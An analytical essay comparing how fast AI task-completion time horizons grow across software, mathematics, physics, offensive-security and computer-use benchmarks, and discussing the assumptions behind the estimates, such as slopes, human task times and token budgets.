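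The LiveCodeBench times may be too close together. Success falls steeply from easy to hard problems, with a measured slope of about 1.4, more than twice METR's usual 0.6. To match METR's own suite, the hard problems would have to take about 40 times as long as the easy ones, not five times. METR thinks that unlikely and suspects that the hard problems are harder in ways that do not make them take longer.

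Mock AIME has the fastest growth of the nine, though much of that growth may come from the correction for human failure. Kwa, who had sat the AIME four times, assumed that contestants divide the exam's 180 minutes among its 15 questions so that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. That gives times from about 5 to 24 minutes. Kwa then divided these times by a strong contestant's estimated success rates, which fall from 98% on the first question to 10% on the last. This raises the last question's time to about four hours, longer than the whole exam.

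The correction stretches the range of times from 2.3 doublings to 5.6, a k of about 2.4. Without it, the doubling time would be roughly seven months instead of three. The correction is reasonable, because a question that nine out of ten strong contestants get wrong is harder than its 24-minute time suggests. But METR did not make the same correction on its own suite, and in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, counting failed human attempts on that suite changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The three-month doubling time on Mock AIME is therefore weak evidence that AI was improving faster at mathematics than at software.

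A later study with recorded human times gives better evidence. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) analysed 3,840 attempts by AI systems at 50 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve with the help of code. Holmes and Schmitt fitted METR's success curve to the results for each problem, so they did not need to assume a slope. They found that the horizon doubled about every 75 days, based on seven frontier models released from March 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the longest horizon, at 4.3 hours.

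The level again depends on which solvers the researchers count. The website records how long after publication each person submitted a correct answer, and Holmes and Schmitt average the five fastest times. GPT-5.4's horizon is 2.7 hours if they use only the fastest person and 107 hours if they use the fastest 50, many of whom may have started days after publication.

The doubling time is more reliable, because a stretched time scale would have shortened it but also flattened the success curves. For most of the models, the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons implies a slope of around 1, steeper than on METR's tasks. With that slope and a doubling time of 75 days, a model's chance of solving a given problem would rise from 50% to about 99% in a year. With the slope of 0.6 and four-month doubling time typical of METR's tasks, it would rise to about 86%. Progress therefore seems to have been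 faster on these puzzles than on METR's software tasks, although the puzzles also require code, which models write much faster than people do.

### The assumed slope for computer use

When METR compared its two fitting methods on mathematics, science and programming, the shortcut method showed horizons growing faster each time. The clearest case is LiveCodeBench, where the real slope is well above 0.6, so the shortcut turns moderately better scores into much longer horizons. On the AIME, the data for the shortcut probably lacked some models from early 2024.

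METR's explanation for GPQA Diamond is less convincing. METR points out that the strongest models have low slopes there. But for a model that gets most questions right, a lower slope means a longer horizon, which should make growth faster under the exact method. The difference may instead arise because METR leaves models with a slope below 0.25 out of the exact trend.

METR had no task-level results for OSWorld, WebArena or MATH, so the finding that horizons for computer use grow about as fast as those for software depends on the assumed slope. If the slope on OSWorld were as steep as on LiveCodeBench, an estimated doubling time of four months would become about nine.

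The original OSWorld results allow a rough check of the slope. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that can read images, completed 16.8% of the tasks that took students less than a minute and 4.6% of those that took more than three minutes. If typical tasks in those two groups take 40 seconds and five minutes, the slope is about 0.5. The students failed half of the long tasks but only 15% of the short ones, whereas METR corrected all OSWorld times by the same factor. Correcting each group separately lowers the slope to about 0.4. The time horizon for computer use would then have grown somewhat faster than METR estimated, though results from one weak 2024 model are not enough to establish this.

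The short horizons on computer use are much harder to attribute to errors in task times. *WebArena* (2023) reports that five graduate students averaged 110 seconds on its tasks, while *OSWorld* reports a median of 35 seconds for students who tried a sample of them. Even if this whole threefold difference were an error, it would account for little of a 40- to 100-fold gap. The times for OSWorld's longest tasks may be too long, since Epoch AI suspects that the students spent much of that time learning unfamiliar programs.

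Inaccurate clicking partly explains the gap. In a sample of 550 failed attempts by GPT-4V on OSWorld, more than three quarters involved clicks in the wrong place, often after the model had planned the right steps. But METR notes that this might not explain the poor results on WebArena, where models can read the structure of a page as text.

### Is software typical?

METR's study suggests that fast horizon growth does not depend on something specific to software. Models answer the science questions in GPQA Diamond without writing a program, and for MATH, METR left out systems that used code or other tools. Horizons on both benchmarks grew at rates in the same range as software horizons. The human times are too inaccurate to rank the domains within that range, but the errors would have to be much larger to hide a domain whose horizon was not growing.

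Computer use is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of it is coding. Epoch AI reviewed a later version of OSWorld and found that about 15% of the tasks require only typed commands, and that in another 30% a model can replace much of the clicking with commands and short Python programs. A model that improved only at coding would therefore also score higher on OSWorld.

The choice of benchmarks also favours fast growth. In its January note, METR says that benchmark developers mostly make tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in one or two years. Researchers have little reason to build a benchmark for work on which they expect no progress, so that work would be missing from a comparison like this one. Benchmark tasks are also usually cheap to run and score, so AI developers can train models on similar ones by rewarding correct answers. Mathematics, science questions and programming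 all have answers that a computer can check. Fast growth on all three is equally consistent with a general trend in AI ability and with fast progress only on tasks that can be checked this way.

The nine benchmarks leave out most paid work. METR names management and nursing as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and none of the benchmarks tests their main skills. Horizons in other areas could be almost any length. METR quotes a remark that chess programs plausibly have horizons of years, while its January note puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

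Computer use is also the only domain in the study where horizons were still very short, so METR could not tell whether lagging domains usually catch up or stall. The answer affects forecasts of when AI could take over a whole job, because that date depends on the last skill to be automated. OSWorld 2.0, a later release from the group behind OSWorld, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI. If the computer-use horizon doubles every four months from two minutes in March 2025, agents would complete half of 1.6-hour tasks by about January 2027.

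## New horizon studies: security tasks and answers without written reasoning

METR had only overall scores for several of its nine benchmarks, so it had to assume a slope for their success curves. Researchers in offensive security, the work of finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, have avoided this problem by running the models themselves and fitting curves to the results. Security overlaps heavily with programming, so these studies mainly show how far the software trend extends to a neighbouring field. *Think Fast*, a June 2026 paper, covers several domains but tests models without letting them reason in writing, and the horizons it reports grow only about half as fast as METR's.

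### Six minutes on the first security curve

The first security curve was a hobby project by a software engineer. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, ran nine models, from GPT-2 to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 552 tasks from five sets:

| Task set | Tasks | Human times | Source of the times |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 200 | 1–30 seconds | Peters did some of the tasks and estimated the rest |
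| NL2Bash | 162 | 4 seconds–4 minutes | estimates made with AI help |
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | 10 seconds–10 minutes | estimates made with AI help |
| NYU CTF | 50 | 2 minutes–6 hours | estimates made with AI help |
| CyBench | 40 | 2 minutes–25 hours | mostly the fastest team's time in a contest |

Tasks in the first two sets require short terminal commands. The other three sets come from "capture the flag" contests, in which players look for a hidden piece of text in a deliberately vulnerable system. Each model had one attempt per task and, on the contest problems, at most 15 or 25 actions.

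The best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every five months. The best model METR had measured at the time had a horizon of about an hour.

Much of that tenfold gap may come from the human times. The fastest team in an international contest is probably far quicker than a contractor hired by METR, and Peters also used the CyBench times as a guide when estimating times for the other contest problems. In a discussion of the study, Peters agreed that this could be a significant reason for the short horizons. On Project Euler, basing the human times on the fastest 50 solvers instead of the fastest one changed GPT-5.4's horizon 40-fold, so a tenfold effect is plausible. Peters also suggested that the work itself differs, because one wrong step can ruin an attempt on a security task without producing a useful error message, while a programmer usually gets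 something to debug.

Another weakness of the five-month doubling time is that it depends heavily on the estimate for GPT-2. A line that doubles every five months and reaches six minutes in June 2025 must start at about 0.03 seconds in November 2019, when GPT-2 came out. No task in the study is nearly that short, so the early part of the line is an extrapolation.

### Three hours, with times from professionals

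*Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025) listed the changes the study needed: several attempts per task, more models, time estimates from a security professional, and long tasks based on real vulnerabilities instead of contest puzzles. Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit that grew out of this work, published the follow-up in 2026. It added two benchmarks of real vulnerabilities, CVE-Bench and CyberGym, to the original five. Ten offensive security professionals helped calibrate the times for 291 tasks.

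Clark (2026) reports the main results in *Import AI 452*. The horizon doubled every 9.8 months across frontier models since 2019, and every 5.7 months across those since 2024. Two models from early 2026 had the longest 50% horizons, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex at 3.1 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 at 3.2 hours, both above the trend lines. GLM-5, the newest open-weight model in the study, was 5.7 months behind the best closed models.

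The two studies don't form a single series, because most of the apparent jump between them comes from the new tasks, times and test conditions. Going from six minutes in June 2025 to 3.2 hours in February 2026 would take five doublings, or one every seven weeks, but the Lyptus trend implies that the best models of mid-2025 already had horizons of about an hour.

The long-run doubling time of 9.8 months is longer than METR's six and a half months and the five months in Peters's first study. Here too, the result depends heavily on the oldest model. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the Lyptus curve starts at about 30 seconds for GPT-2. METR's starts at about two seconds. From GPT-2 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about 8.6 times on the Lyptus tasks and 14.4 times on METR's. Two thirds of that difference, 3.9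 doublings, comes from the higher starting point, and the other 1.9 come from Opus 4.6's shorter horizon. Whether GPT-2 could handle two-second or 30-second security tasks has little practical importance, so the rates since 2024 are a better basis for comparing security with software.

### Did security speed up when software did?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has its own set of security tasks and mostly reports 80% horizons. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. On METR's first suite, the same model had a 50% horizon of 122 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of about 25 minutes with a slope of 0.6. The two 80% horizons differ by a factor of about 1.5, compared with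 the tenfold gap in Peters's first study. Differences in human times could easily produce a gap this small.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that security horizons doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, for models since late 2024. Leaving out any single model moves that figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a rate from METR's data for roughly the same period, again at 80% success:

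| Study | Success rate | Models released | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, first study | 50% | 2019 to mid-2025 | about 5 months |
| Lyptus Research | 50% | since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research | 50% | since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| AISI | 80% | since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| METR's software tasks, calculated by AISI | 80% | since late 2024 | 4.2 months |

The difference between 4.7 and 4.2 months is too small to mean much, especially because the two series include slightly different models. Lyptus finds slower growth than AISI, though its data start earlier and it uses a different success rate.

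Growth in security horizons sped up by a factor of 1.7 in the Lyptus data, compared with 1.8 on METR's first suite and 2.2 on its second over the same periods. It is much harder to tell whether the changes came at the same time, because Lyptus tested no models between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, and the pace could have changed at any point in that gap. AISI's revision of its doubling time from eight months to 4.7 might suggest a later change, around the end of 2025, but the earlier estimate used even fewer models and may have understated the pace.

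Progress in the two fields can differ widely over a few months. Peters notes that OpenAI's success rate on CVE-Bench rose from 40% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 80% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. With a slope of 0.6, that is about three doublings of the horizon. On METR's software tasks, the same step between models added 25 minutes to a horizon of more than two hours, or a quarter of a doubling. Even if the slope on CVE-Bench were twice as steep, the gain in doublings would still be six times that on METR's tasks. OpenAI may have worked on security in particular that autumn, or the agents may have had better tools. Either way, a doubling time based on two or three models from one company would be very unreliable.

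### Mythos Preview and the end of the scale

Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did much better than AISI's trend predicted. How much better is unclear, because AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. METR's suite reached its limit at about the same point, so neither group could measure how far the newest models had advanced.

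Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* offers a rough comparison that does not use human times, combining about fifteen security benchmarks into a single index. Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 is two to three months ahead. If the same seven-month lead applied to AISI's horizons, it would equal one and a half doublings, making Mythos Preview's horizon nearly three times as long as the trend predicted. GPT-5.5's smaller lead is more consistent with a large advance by Anthropic than with faster progress at every company, but two models are too few to tell.

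Progress continued with later models. AISI also tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks with many connected steps. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger defences than earlier ones and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, with their security safeguards switched off, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Results from one range cannot show whether the horizon still doubles every four or five months, because a jump from no successes to complete success is compatible with many growth rates.

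### Text tasks from many occupations

Security is close to software, so matching rates in the two fields are weak evidence about other work. Clark describes a broader study from MIT, in which workers made 17,000 judgements of AI performance on about 3,000 tasks from a wide range of occupations. All the tasks at least partly involve text. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the length of tasks that the best models completed with a 50% success rate rose from 3–4 hours to one week.

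If a week means 40 working hours, the horizon doubled about every 4.3 months. That looks almost identical to METR's software trend, but the success curves are very different. At the start of the period, models succeeded on 70% of one-minute tasks and half of those that took three or four hours. The implied slope was about 0.11 then and 0.16 by the end, both below METR's cut-off of 0.25.

With curves this flat, the success rate on a task of three and a half hours would have risen only from 50% to about 64% over those 15 months. On METR's tasks, with a slope of 0.6 and a doubling time of four months, it would have risen from 50% to about 90%. Measured by the chance of completing a given task, AI was improving much more slowly at general office work than at software, even though comparing only doubling times would make the two look equally fast.

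The curve could be flat because length has little to do with how hard these tasks are for AI, or because the workers misestimated times or differed in how strictly they judged. The MIT researchers put more weight on success rates than on horizons. They project that models will reach success rates of 80% to 95% on most such tasks by 2029, with work that is just good enough.

### Longer horizons from larger budgets

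A model's horizon also depends on how many tokens it can use per task. In the main Lyptus results, the limit was two million, counting both reasoning and actions. The Decoder reports that raising it to ten million increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. That is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the Lyptus rate.

Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours on METR's software tasks and 3.2 hours on the Lyptus security tasks, but a budget five times as large would probably close most of that gap.

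The budget can also change the doubling time, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. If the larger budget gave the newest models 1.8 extra doublings and Claude 3 Opus none, the horizon would have doubled almost six times in 23 months instead of four, and the doubling time would fall from 5.7 months to 4.0. Older models would probably gain a little too, so the true doubling time should lie between these two figures.

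AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5, for example, failed some attempts at one of the six long tasks with the limit but solved it every time without the limit. The limit probably makes growth look slower than it is for a user who can pay for more tokens.

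### Answers without written reasoning

*Think Fast* restricts models much more than a token limit does, by requiring them to answer without first working through the problem in writing. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it produces, so writing down intermediate steps gives it more computation and lets it build on earlier results. A model that must answer immediately also can't run a program, read the error and correct itself, as an agent with tools can.

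Under these conditions the 50% horizon doubled every 373 days, compared with 182 days for METR's agent tasks. That is about twofold growth a year rather than fourfold. After three years, the horizon would be about eight times as long at the slower rate and 65 times as long at the faster one.

The two trends match closely up to GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, roughly as one would expect if written reasoning and tools cause the later gap. METR's horizons for the earliest models depend mainly on the SWAA tasks, which are too short to need much reasoning. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were also poor at using tools. Later models learned to plan, check their work and recover from errors, all of which help on METR's tasks. Part of the fast growth since GPT-4 may therefore come from better use of written reasoning and tools, on top of slower growth in what models can do without them.

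Other evidence supports this. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that on GPQA, MATH and mock AIME questions, GPT-4o would have needed on the order of ten times as much training compute to match o1, one of the first models that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. But a single gain like this would raise the horizon once, after which growth would return to its old pace. The gap between the two trends will keep widening only if developers keep improving how models reason and use tools, or keep letting them use more tokens. The Lyptus result with ten million tokens suggests that models in early 2026 still had much to gain from larger token budgets.

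*Think Fast* acknowledges the main weakness of the comparison, which is that METR's tasks are mostly software and research projects for agents, while its own come from several domains. Slower progress outside software could produce some of the gap even if written reasoning made no difference. METR's results on existing benchmarks are evidence that this doesn't explain the whole gap, since horizons on mathematics and science questions grew at rates similar to those for software when models could reason in writing.

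Errors in the human times are a less likely cause. A k of about 0.5 would turn a doubling time of 182 days into 373, but an error like that across all task lengths would also have separated the two trends before GPT-4. It could explain the later gap only if it mainly affected the longer tasks.

The slower trend also isn't a clean measure of the underlying model's ability. Developers train their models to reason before answering, because that is how people use them, and have little incentive to improve the answers a model gives without reasoning. Some skills may also appear only when the model can write. For example, a model could be able to carry out a long calculation in writing but fail to do it in one step.

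Appendix A.9 of *Think Fast* also estimates growth separately for each domain, but the estimates are noisy, so they are weak evidence on whether models that cannot reason in writing improve faster at coding than at other subjects. A more direct test of the effect of written reasoning would give the same models the same tasks both with and without reasoning and tools. If the two horizons grew at different rates, the choice of tasks could not explain the difference.

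## Score gains in mathematics, science and computer use since 2025

Since mid-2025, most new results in mathematics, science and computer use have been percentages without human completion times for each task, so they have no fitted time-horizon curve. Two scores from different dates still allow a rough comparison with software, because they show how fast the log-odds of success are rising. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so they are 0 at a 50% success rate and 2.2 at 90%. On METR's software tasks, a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length and a horizon doubling time of 3.6 to 4 months imply that the log-odds rise by 0.15 to 0.17 a month.

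### FrontierMath: from 5% to 97.6%

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of unpublished mathematics problems. Its hardest part, Tier 4, launched in July 2025 with 48 research-level problems, and the best model at the time solved about 5% of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 97.6% on a revised Tier 4, compared with 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

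| Test | Period | Change in best score | Rise in log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 to September 2026 | 5% to 97.6% | 0.47 |
| Project Euler | March 2025 to March 2026 | from the fitted curve | about 0.4 |
| METR's software tasks | recent trend | from the fitted curve | 0.15–0.17 |
| SWE-bench Pro | September 2025 to June 2026 | under 45% to 80% | about 0.18 |
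| OSWorld-Verified (computer use) | July 2025 to August 2026 | 44% to 86% | 0.17 |

By this measure, mathematics improved almost three times as fast as software. The last few points of the FrontierMath score have little effect on this result. Near 100%, a single problem changes the log-odds a lot, but stopping at Fable 5's 87.8%, about 11 months after the launch, still gives a log-odds gain of 0.45 a month. The revision of the problem set probably matters little too. The published percentages would fit a set of 41 problems. Even if all seven missing problems were faulty and no model could solve them, removing them would only raise GPT-5.4 Pro's score from 38% to 44%.

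OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI keeps private, a difference that Epoch AI found could be due to chance. If the model had trained on the shared problems, it should have done better on them than on the private ones.

The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra shows the same pattern within one company. According to OpenAI's published scores, log-odds rose by 2.1 on FrontierMath and by 1.8 on Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific research workflows. On four coding benchmarks, the gains ranged from under 0.1 (DeepSWE) to 0.9 (an internal benchmark of database migrations). Faulty tests may hold down some of the coding scores, as they did on SWE-bench Verified, but such faults would have to be very common to explain a gap this large.

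Converting the FrontierMath scores into a doubling time requires assuming a slope. With a slope of 0.6, the horizon would have doubled 11 times in 14 months, or every five to six weeks. With a slope of 1, as on Project Euler, it would have doubled about every nine weeks, which is close to the 75 days that Holmes and Schmitt measured there. Estimating the horizon's length, rather than its doubling time, requires a human time for each problem, and even timing people might not settle it. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint, so a mathematician timed on the problem might well have used the longer, intended method.

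### Physics calculations that take an expert a day

For physics, there is at least a rough estimate of how long the problems take people. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. Chandra and colleagues estimate that a typical one takes a world expert about a day or less, and someone in a neighbouring field considerably longer. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it so that the old answer no longer applied. For example, one problem changes a black-hole calculation from five dimensions to four. A co-author of the original paper solved the new version in about a day, and Chandra and colleagues think the few other people able to do it would have needed several days.

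With web search, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of under $3 each, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have gotten several more wrong, but the experts checked and found mistakes in their own solutions. Without web search, both models solved 46.

If every problem takes eight hours, a 98% success rate implies a horizon of about 120 hours with a slope of 1 and about 720 hours with a slope of 0.6. Neither figure means much, because both depend on a single failure that had little to do with the problem's length. No agent solved that problem, which asks for a differential equation that would produce a given curve. Its authors concede that it plays on the terms in the question.

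It makes more sense to start from Astra's horizon on METR's tasks and compare the success rate it implies with the physics result. The reported horizon of about one working week implies 80% success on eight-hour tasks, well below the 98% Astra achieved in physics. The real gap is probably wider, because a specialist reworking their own calculation has about as much context as a worker can have, unlike METR's contractors. If a physicist from a neighbouring field would need three days, METR's curve implies a success rate of only 61%.

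These problems suit AI systems, though, because each has a definite numerical answer that known techniques can reach. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist must choose a theory and a question worth asking before doing such a calculation. In their experience, current agents choose problems poorly and rarely switch to a better one when stuck. They know of no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by an autonomous agent.

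Scores are also lower when graders assess the argument as well as the answer. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on deriving published results and then on working out what would follow if the theoretical conditions changed. The models fully solved 49% to 68% of the derivations and 19% to 74% of the problems with changed conditions. Their faults included conceptual errors and missing arguments. Low physics scores can also result from flawed tests. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had experts re-grade answers and concluded that some evaluations were broken and that leading benchmarks were close to saturation.

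### Why famous open problems fit no curve

AI agents have also solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. These problems don't belong on a horizon chart, even as tasks of a hundred years or more.

No human has solved an open problem, so there are no completion times to average, and correcting for failed attempts would mean dividing by a success rate of zero. The number of years the problem has been open can't be used instead. OpenAI reports that Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other. The best bound had been 246 for more than a decade, until mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240. Nobody worked on the bound full-time for that decade, and anyone who starts now can also use methods that other people developed.

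The AI side of the calculation is just as unclear. A success rate has to include failures as well as famous solutions, and nobody has published a full list of the open problems that agents tried and failed to solve.

The number of attempts also makes it hard to infer a single agent's horizon. About 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, according to Live Science. Suppose, unrealistically, that they had all worked independently, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a proof. At least one would almost certainly have succeeded, and a proof checker could have identified the correct proof. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, the success rate falls to one in a thousand at 11.5 doublings above the horizon. A model with a 40-hour horizon would therefore succeed that often on tasks of about 116,000 hours, or 58 working years. So a large team can solve a problem of that length even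 if a single agent's horizon is only a working week. The agents presumably shared ideas, which makes the inference harder still.

### OSWorld since mid-2025

In 2025, models scored a little over 40% on OSWorld and people about 73%. Epoch AI expected scores above 85% by the end of that year. Progress was slower. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results for the corrected version of the test, has these as the highest scores at each date:

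| Date of result | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

These scores come from single models working from screenshots. Agent systems that combine models or add programming tools have scored higher, reaching 72.6% in December 2025 and 90.2% in July 2026. Around the start of 2026, models therefore overtook the students who set the human score.

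OSWorld no longer separates the best models. R&D World (2026) lists Claude Mythos Preview at 85.4% and its successor Mythos 5 at 85.0%, although Mythos 5 was better on SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI reviewed the test and estimated that about 10% of the tasks have serious errors. In one task, the user asks to zoom out "a little bit", and the grader accepts any amount. In another, the user asks for cars available on two dates, and the grader fails any answer that doesn't also set the pick-up time to noon. About another 10% of the tasks depend on live websites, and the developers keep editing the instructions. Many instructions are also ambiguous, so OSWorld partly measures how well a model guesses what the task's author meant.

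### Turning a score into minutes

To convert an OSWorld score p into a horizon, we can pretend that every task takes the students' median time of 112 seconds and solve the success curve for h:

h = 112 seconds × 2^(ln(p / (1 − p)) / β)

For a score of 75%, the odds are three to one and ln 3 is 1.10. Dividing by a slope of 0.6 gives 1.83 doublings, so the horizon is 3.6 times 112 seconds, or 6.6 minutes. The table also shows results for slopes of 0.4, the rough estimate from OSWorld's original results, and 1.4, which METR found on programming contests.

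| Score | β = 0.4 | β = 0.6 | β = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.9 min | 1.2 min | 1.5 min |
| 75% | 13 min | 6.6 min | 3.2 min |
| 90% | 84 min | 24 min | 5.5 min |

The three columns roughly agree at 40%, which is close to the point where the slope has no effect, but differ by a factor of 15 at 90%. The doubling time also depends on the slope. Between Claude Sonnet 4 and Fable 5, which are about a year apart, the horizon doubles every 3.5 months with a slope of 0.6, every 2.4 months with a slope of 0.4 and every 8 months with a slope of 1.4.

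Other assumptions matter nearly as much. With a slope of 0.6, Fable 5's score of 86% implies a horizon of 15 minutes. If 5% of the tasks are impossible to pass, the same score implies 25 minutes, and if 10% are, it implies a little over an hour. The share of impossible tasks can be at most 9.8%, because one system scored 90.2%. If the tasks differ in length, with half taking 30 seconds and half taking seven minutes, Fable 5's horizon is again 25 minutes, even though the geometric mean is still about 112 seconds.

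Scores also depend on how many actions a model may take. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps and 62.9% with a limit of 100, a difference of 1.4 doublings. We can't work out human times by counting actions, either. On the tasks in *OS-Omni* (2026), which cover five operating systems, people needed the most actions on macOS and the fewest on Android, yet they finished faster on macOS than on Android.

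### Computer tasks of an hour and a half

The conversion can be checked against the much longer workflows in XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which have a median length of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim, which requires it to read the policy, match emailed receipts to bank charges, account for a new email that arrives partway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. Workflows have 27 checkpoints on average, and a run must meet all of them to pass. When the test came out in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 20.6% of the workflows.

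Two annotators recorded a time range for each task, which gives success rates by length:

| Human time | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 45 min | 25 | 20% | 24% |
| 45–90 min | 21 | 19% | 19% |
| 90–137 min | 24 | 17% | 17% |
| 137–163 min | 21 | 5% | 5% |
| 163–360 min | 17 | 0% | 0% |

Using a typical length for each band gives a slope of 0.5 to 0.6 for both models. Because each model had only about 15 successes, the true slope could be between about 0.1 and 1.1.

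The two versions of OSWorld together give a better estimate. Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% on tasks of about two minutes and 20.6% on tasks of about 1.6 hours. A success curve through both points has a slope of 0.52 and crosses 50% at a horizon of 16 minutes. For GPT-5.5, which scored 78.7% and 13.0%, the slope is 0.56 and the horizon is 9 minutes. The single-length conversion, which used only the short tasks and assumed a slope of 0.6, gave 12 and 8 minutes. The estimates agree more closely than expected for such a crude method, and some of the agreement may be luck, because the longer tasks are also graded much more strictly.

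*OSWorld 2.0* argues that time-horizon trends from software carry over only partly to computer use. Of the tasks that take people less than half an hour, 44% were hard for agents and only 11% were easy. Some of these tasks require actions that are trivial for a person but not for a system working from occasional screenshots, such as closing a pop-up that keeps moving. But the percentages imply a group of only 9 or 18 tasks, and a model with a nine-minute horizon should fail most 20-minute tasks anyway. The slopes suggest that task length matters about as much in computer use as it does on METR's software tasks.

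Later models have done better, although their scores are hard to compare. Steel.dev's OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard lists strict pass rates of 31.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 32.0% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Claude Fable 5.1 has 41.7%, but Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for that run. OpenAI reports only a partial score for GPT-6 Astra, which met 72.6% of checkpoints on a subset of the tasks. Partial scores cannot be used in the horizon formula. Opus 5's strict score implies a horizon of 39 minutes, while its partial score of 68.3% on the same run would imply almost four hours.

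Task horizons for computer use are still much shorter than those for software. On METR's tasks, o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes in December 2024, about 19 months before Opus 5 reached the same horizon on computer tasks. In 2025, METR estimated the lag at about two years. METR's latest trend line gives a software horizon of roughly 22 hours for August 2026, over 30 times as long as Opus 5's on computer tasks, compared with a gap of 40 to 100 times in 2025. The gap may have narrowed a little, but the change is smaller than the uncertainty in the conversion.

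Trouble reading the screen explains less of the gap than it did for GPT-4V. On the new tasks, *OSWorld 2.0* found this problem in 20% of GPT-5.5's runs and 46% of Opus 4.7's. About 85% of both models' runs ended with a result that was plausible but wrong in some detail. Agents lost track of instructions, missed messages that arrived while they were working, and submitted work without checking it.

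Better coding can get around only some of this. GPT-5.5 worked mainly through code and files on 77 of the 108 tasks, and got a passing score in a browser game by writing a script to play it. Opus 4.7 worked that way on only 15 tasks but completed slightly more tasks overall.

Raising the task horizon from 39 minutes to 1.6 hours takes 1.3 more doublings. If each doubling takes four months, agents would pass half of these tasks around the end of 2026, close to the January 2027 date implied by METR's 2025 figures.

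## Freelance software jobs priced in dollars

Timing people on long tasks is expensive, and estimates made by reading a task can be far off. The price of a freelance job avoids both problems. If a client paid a freelancer $1,000 to fix a bug, the two already agreed on that figure with their own money at stake. Dollar amounts are also easy to understand for people who don't know what a task horizon is.

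### A million dollars of Upwork jobs

Miserendino and colleagues at OpenAI released the best-known benchmark of this kind, SWE-Lancer, in February 2025. It contains about 1,400 software jobs, worth $1 million in total, from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The jobs average about $700, but according to The Decoder, prices range from $50 for a simple bug fix to $32,000 for a large new feature. A typical $1,000 job was to find out why a user's profile picture differed from page to page.

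In some of the tasks, the model has to change the software's code. In the rest, it acts as a manager and chooses between solutions that human developers proposed. For example, in a task about inserting images in an iPhone app, the model has to compare how the proposals handle different clipboard formats and how often they would ask the user for permission.

Experienced developers wrote end-to-end tests for the coding jobs and checked the tests three times. These tests use the product as a user would. The test for the profile picture job logs in, uploads a picture and views it from another account. Such a test is harder to pass by accident than a test of one function.

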